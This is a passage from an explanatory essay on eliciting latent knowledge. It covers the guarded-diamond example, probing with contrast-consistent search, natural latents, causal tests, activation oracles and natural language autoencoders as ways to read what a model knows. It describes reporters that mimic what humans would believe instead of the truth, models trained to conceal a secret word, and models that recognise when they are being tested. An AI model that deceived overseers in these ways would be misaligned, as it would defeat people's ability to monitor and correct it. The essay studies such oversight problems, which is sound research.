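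Researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue that common measures of similarity can be misleading. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models tend to score higher partly because of their size and partly because researchers combine scores from many pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, and most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Larger models still matched more closely in which items are nearest neighbours, but less so in how far apart those neighbours are.

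In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can make the trend disappear when it is applied to the highest score among many layers, as Gröger and colleagues did. Overall convergence therefore remains an open question. If models agree only about neighbours, a matching method that compares all distances has less shared structure to use, although a sufficiently irregular network of neighbours could still identify each of its members.

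Even genuine similarity between models may not come from learning about the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so much of the resemblance must come from the models' shared design. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what models are converging towards. The high scores for random networks mean that a similarity score alone is weak evidence of a shared picture of reality. Training may still contribute to the similarity, since trained models could resemble one another for different reasons than random ones do.

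*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that agreement between models might reflect a spurious correlation unless something else fixes what the representations are about. Vec2vec illustrates how much this other information matters. Jha and colleagues used it to translate embeddings from a model they treated as unknown into those of a second model. For some pairs of models, they could recover information from as many as 80% of a set of company emails, using only the unknown model's embeddings of them. But they could enter any text into the second model and see which vector it produced, so they already knew how its vectors were connected to words. If they had been unable to run text through either model, even a perfect translation would only have paired one set of unreadable vectors with another.

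## Translating a human question into an AI's world model

Researchers who can run text through a model can learn which of its vectors go with which words. This doesn't tell them how to read the model's internal state in cases where nobody can check the answer, which are often the cases people most want to ask about.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* uses the current camera images to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out a possible plan. People judge which predicted images look good, and the AI searches for plans that lead to such images. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow. Some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted images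 would still look good.

To predict those images correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft or the tampering somewhere in its variables. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that reads these variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond there?" The obvious method is to train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in the others. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

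- The *direct translator* reports the predictor's own variable for the diamond, or works out the answer from several variables. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted images, works out what a person looking at the screen would believe, and reports that.

Both reporters get a perfect score if people make no mistakes in the training cases, and the human simulator scores higher if they do.

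### Counting the rules that fit

A toy example shows how much the checked answers leave open. Suppose the predictor has only three yes/no variables, giving eight possible states: whether the diamond is there, whether the camera is sound, and whether a fake picture stored in the camera shows a diamond. The camera shows the room if it is sound and the fake picture if someone has tampered with it.

People can check the answer only in the four states where the camera is sound. A rule for answering "Is the diamond there?" must get those four right, but it can say yes or no in each of the other four. So 2⁴ = 16 rules fit every checked answer. Both reporters are among them, and they disagree in two of the four states that nobody can check:

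| Diamond there? | Fake picture shows a diamond? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

The other 14 rules include "say yes whenever the camera is not sound". If we add a fourth variable, such as whether it is raining, there are eight states that nobody can check, so 2⁸ = 256 rules fit. More examples of the states people can already check would not rule out any of these rules.

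The count resembles Newman's problem. The checked answers are like observational terms, and the unchecked answers are like theoretical terms. As in Ketland's theorem, getting the checked answers right leaves the unchecked ones almost entirely open. This comparison is an inference from the two arguments, and Christiano and colleagues' argument does not depend on it.

The parallel is also incomplete. Researchers can intervene on the predictor's variables to investigate the causal role of each one, whereas Russell's unperceived events were inaccessible. People also already know what "diamond" means. Only one of the 16 rules gives the right answer in all eight states, and the difficulty is making sure that training produces that rule.

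One remedy is to check more states. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the case correctly. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer considers only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates an observer who considers all 100 gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but the same objection would apply to whatever people and their assistants still do not understand.

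Christiano and colleagues conclude that better training data is not enough, and that we need some further reason to prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

### Logical consistency

One possible reason is that true answers must be consistent with one another. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) used this idea to look for truth inside language models without labelled answers. Its method, *contrast-consistent search*, assumes that few other features of a model are consistent in this way.

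A researcher turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. A *probe*, which is a simple function of the activations, then gives each text a number between 0 and 1. These numbers, p(yes) and p(no), should behave like the probabilities that the two texts are true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following sum as small as possible over all the questions:

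[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second is zero only when at least one of them is 0, which discourages the probe from giving every text 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could assign p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse to all others. Both terms would be zero for every question, though the probe has nothing to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that we can change any probe to sort the questions however we like without changing its score.

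All 16 rules for the diamond also pass this test, as long as each one gives opposite answers to "Is the diamond there?" and "Is the diamond missing?"

The proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training finds them or that any of them are simple. So Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes had instead learned to detect the added word, with 100% accuracy.

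They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict her opinion, which makes them much like human simulators. When the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion on one group of texts. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe.

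*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reformulates the method so that it has an exact solution, which doesn't depend on the probe's random starting values. The new version performs about as well as the original. Repeated runs should now give the same result, but that result could still be a probe for Alice's opinion. The method also still depends on human choices because researchers have to build datasets with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

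A stronger check would compare answers across many situations. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but a person could see the tampering in only one of them. If a reporter mentions tampering only in that case, it is probably a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could pass even this check by working out which answers would look consistent to people, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive, since finding such answers might take more computation than translating directly.

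### Simplicity

Simplicity eliminates most of the 16 rules. If a rule may depend on only one thing, either one of the three variables or the picture on the screen, only two still fit the checked answers. The direct translator reports whether the diamond is there, and the human simulator reports whether the screen shows a diamond. The remaining question is which of the two is simpler.

For a large enough predictor, a human simulator might be simpler than a direct translator. The direct translator seems simpler at first because it needs only a map from the predictor's variables to human concepts, while a human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions from images. But the size of the human model is fixed, and the map may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as molecules, atoms or fields, finding a diamond among its variables could take a very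 complicated function.

Christiano and colleagues consider several other penalties, and find a possible counterexample to each:

- *Penalise computation time.* The human simulator has to reason from the images to a conclusion, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the reasoning in the training cases is fairly easy for people, simulating it may still cost less than searching a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one about complexity.
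- *Penalise reading variables that the predictor computes late.* The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the final image, so a direct translator can stop earlier. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the thief takes it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either of these will say that the diamond is there.
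- *Penalise reporters that work with many predictors.* A human simulator needs only the predicted images, so it would work with almost any predictor, while a direct translator depends on the variables of one. But a human simulator could include a description of the right predictor and give nonsense answers for all others. This costs little if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of basic physics might.

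These counterexamples describe predictors that could exist. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any plausible case, because they want one that works however capable AI becomes. Their arguments do not show that preferring simplicity would usually fail, but anyone relying on it would need evidence about the particular predictor.

### Natural latents

Another approach is to translate human terms only into variables that every good model of the same observations must contain in some form. *Natural Latents* gives conditions for this. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that a person and an AI both observe, and let Λ be a hidden variable in the person's model. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

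- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. We can work it out from either of two distant regions of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion in one region gives us almost no information about the other.

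The theorem assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that the AI's hidden variables also satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, a natural latent Λ in the person's model is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's hidden variables, because those variables must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ.

No other variable that satisfies mediation has this guarantee. For example, the AI might use X₁ itself as its hidden variable. Λ is then a function of that variable only if X₁ determines Λ. The same is true of X₂.

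The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the experiment. The two results usually agree unless the coin is nearly fair. In the paper's calculation, knowing the coin's bias leaves roughly 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss.

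This notion of naturalness has an advantage over Lewis's because it depends on probabilities rather than on definitions in the language of physics. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and *Natural Latents* acknowledges that people and AIs would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

The diamond's presence may not be a natural latent either. Suppose the vault has two cameras that differ only by random noise, and a thief can feed the same fake picture to both. Whether the cameras show a diamond is then a natural latent, because we can learn it from either camera, and once we know it, only unrelated noise remains. But we can't learn from either camera whether the diamond is actually there, so that isn't a natural latent. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for what the human simulator reports, but not for what the direct translator reports.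 We could choose other observations, such as the readings of a scale under the diamond, but they would have to remain reliable when the cameras do not.

Some pairs of observations, X₁ and X₂, have no natural latent. For an exact one to exist, X₁ and X₂ must share some feature that each fully determines, and must be independent once we know that feature. *Natural Latents* argues that people and AIs nevertheless tend to arrive at similar concepts. Babies, for instance, learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to.

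Christiano and colleagues are less confident that this will continue. An AI might predict how a society will change using principles that never mention individual people. They worry most about models so messy that people would not recognise any concepts in them. Such a model could still contain enough information to answer a human question, but finding the function of its variables that gives the answer might be very hard.

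### Intervening on a variable

Causal tests use access to the model's variables, which Newman's case lacked. In the three-variable vault, overwriting the diamond variable changes the predicted picture only when the camera is sound, while overwriting the variable for the fake picture changes it only when the camera is not sound. Someone who understands cameras could use this difference to tell the two variables apart, even without labels.

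We can then test a reporter by changing one variable and holding the others fixed. The camera's condition doesn't affect whether the diamond is there, so changing only the camera variable should never change the answer. Of the 16 rules, only the direct translator passes this test in every state. The human simulator fails when the diamond is gone and the fake picture shows one, because its answer changes from no to yes when the camera variable changes from sound to unsound.

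This is a large improvement on 16 rules, but the test relies on human knowledge about diamonds and cameras, and on having found the right variables. Finding them in a real network requires a map, and according to a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, an unrestricted map can itself supply the causal role we were looking for.

Different things can also have the same causal role. A perfect glass copy affects the camera exactly as the diamond does. If the predictor forecasts only images, it may have a single variable for "diamond or perfect copy", and no intervention could then separate the two. A predictor that also had to forecast the result of a hardness test would need to distinguish them.

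### Asking another model to read the activations

Some recent systems use a language model, the *verbaliser*, that is trained to take activations from another model, the *target*, and describe them in ordinary words. These systems don't require anyone to locate a variable.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers that accept activations and a question about them. They used roughly one million training examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the target had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. The correct answers all came from text or labels the researchers already had. This is much like training a reporter on easy cases and hoping it can handle harder ones.

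For harder tests, the researchers used targets with known secrets. Other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The activation oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the targets had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt gave only a name. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained verbaliser got about 5% for the open models. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so at least some of their answers probably came from the target's state. But most of their answers were wrong, and they often answered even with little evidence, because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

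A correct answer may also come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined questions that earlier researchers had used to test verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbaliser that read a Llama model's activations answered 64% correctly on average. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text instead of activations. Li and colleagues could often reconstruct that text from the activations, so a verbaliser might recover what the target had read and then answer from what it already knows.

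They confirmed this danger by giving the two models different knowledge. When only the target had learned about a set of invented people and their attributes, verbalisers answered none of the questions correctly. When only the verbaliser had learned such facts, a trained verbaliser's answers matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. The target had learned nothing about these people, so the verbaliser was presenting its own knowledge as the target's.

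Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that broader training helps, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still gives text reconstruction as a reason such systems are hard to evaluate. One way to reduce the problem is to run two versions of a model on the same text and verbalise only the difference between their activations, since much of what comes from the text should cancel out. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare models trained to conceal a word with their original versions, and recovered the word for most of the models.

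### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a newer kind of verbaliser, which doesn't need correct answers for its main training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbaliser together with a *reconstructor*, a model that has to rebuild the original activation from the verbaliser's text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward. The trained systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

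This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both parts on text summaries written by the language model Claude. The later descriptions often had the right theme but included made-up details, such as a historical source that was not in the original text.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting summaries matter. In a small language model, an autoencoder that started from deliberately false summaries accounted for 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for one that started normally. Yet 99.3% of the claims from the autoencoder with the false start were implausible. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. So a description can work well as a code for an activation while being almost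 entirely false as English.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a related gap in one released system. The reconstructor scored the verbaliser's description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Denamganaï explains that the training rewards a description for matching its own activation and never for ruling out a false alternative. The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone can check them. But to label claims about the model's own processing as true or false, a researcher would already need a solution to the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed.

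Other tests provide further evidence that the descriptions reflect the target's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a rhyming couplet, when a description of its activations suggested that it was about to end with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change to the model. The new ending fitted the edit about half the time. In another test, they edited descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty instead of a reward, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the situation rather than simply making certain words more likely.

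They also asked whether a model believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so, a question whose answer nobody can look up. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for real tests than for ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A verbaliser that recovered the text and guessed from it could produce both results. But the descriptions also changed as expected when the researchers directly manipulated the model's internal awareness of tests, which is harder to explain as a guess from the text.

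Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but cannot state. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, with 32 phrasings of each question. For almost every phrasing, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. This suggests that the activations contain information the model doesn't use when it answers. But the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, has had its own training, so it may be better than the original model at inferring such things.

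The same study was less successful with a question about causes. The researchers gave the model a misleading hint, and when it answered wrongly, they used the descriptions to judge whether the hint was responsible. They could check this judgment by removing the hint and asking again. Performance stopped improving early in training, and changes to the method made no difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They also found that with longer training, some kinds of useful information became less common in the descriptions even as reconstruction improved.

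Finally, they rewarded the verbaliser for true claims and penalised it for false ones, wherever the claims could be checked against the text. Brief training made these claims considerably more accurate, but longer training made the descriptions vague. This method also brings back the original difficulty, because people are again training a reporter on answers they can check.

### Before trusting an answer nobody can check

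Each way of choosing a reporter would need its own evidence:

| Basis for trust | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | No false set of answers passes the same checks, including the beliefs of a well-informed observer |
| Simplicity | For this particular predictor, translating takes less description or computation than simulating a person |
| Natural latents | The human term is a natural latent over observations that are still reliable in the case at hand, and the proposed function is the right one |
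| Causal tests | A restricted map finds the variable, and its effects separate the thing in question from everything that merely looks like it |
| Verbal descriptions | The description changes with the target's state when the text stays the same, and true claims about that state beat similar false ones |

Researchers can test all five by planting answers, as they did with the secret words. The testers know the answer, but neither the reporter's training data nor the text it reads contains it. In the vault, they could remove the diamond themselves, feed the camera a convincing picture, and ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there. A reporter that says "yes" has failed, but one that says "no" has passed only for a kind of tampering people could devise, and a simulation of a well-informed person might have passed too.
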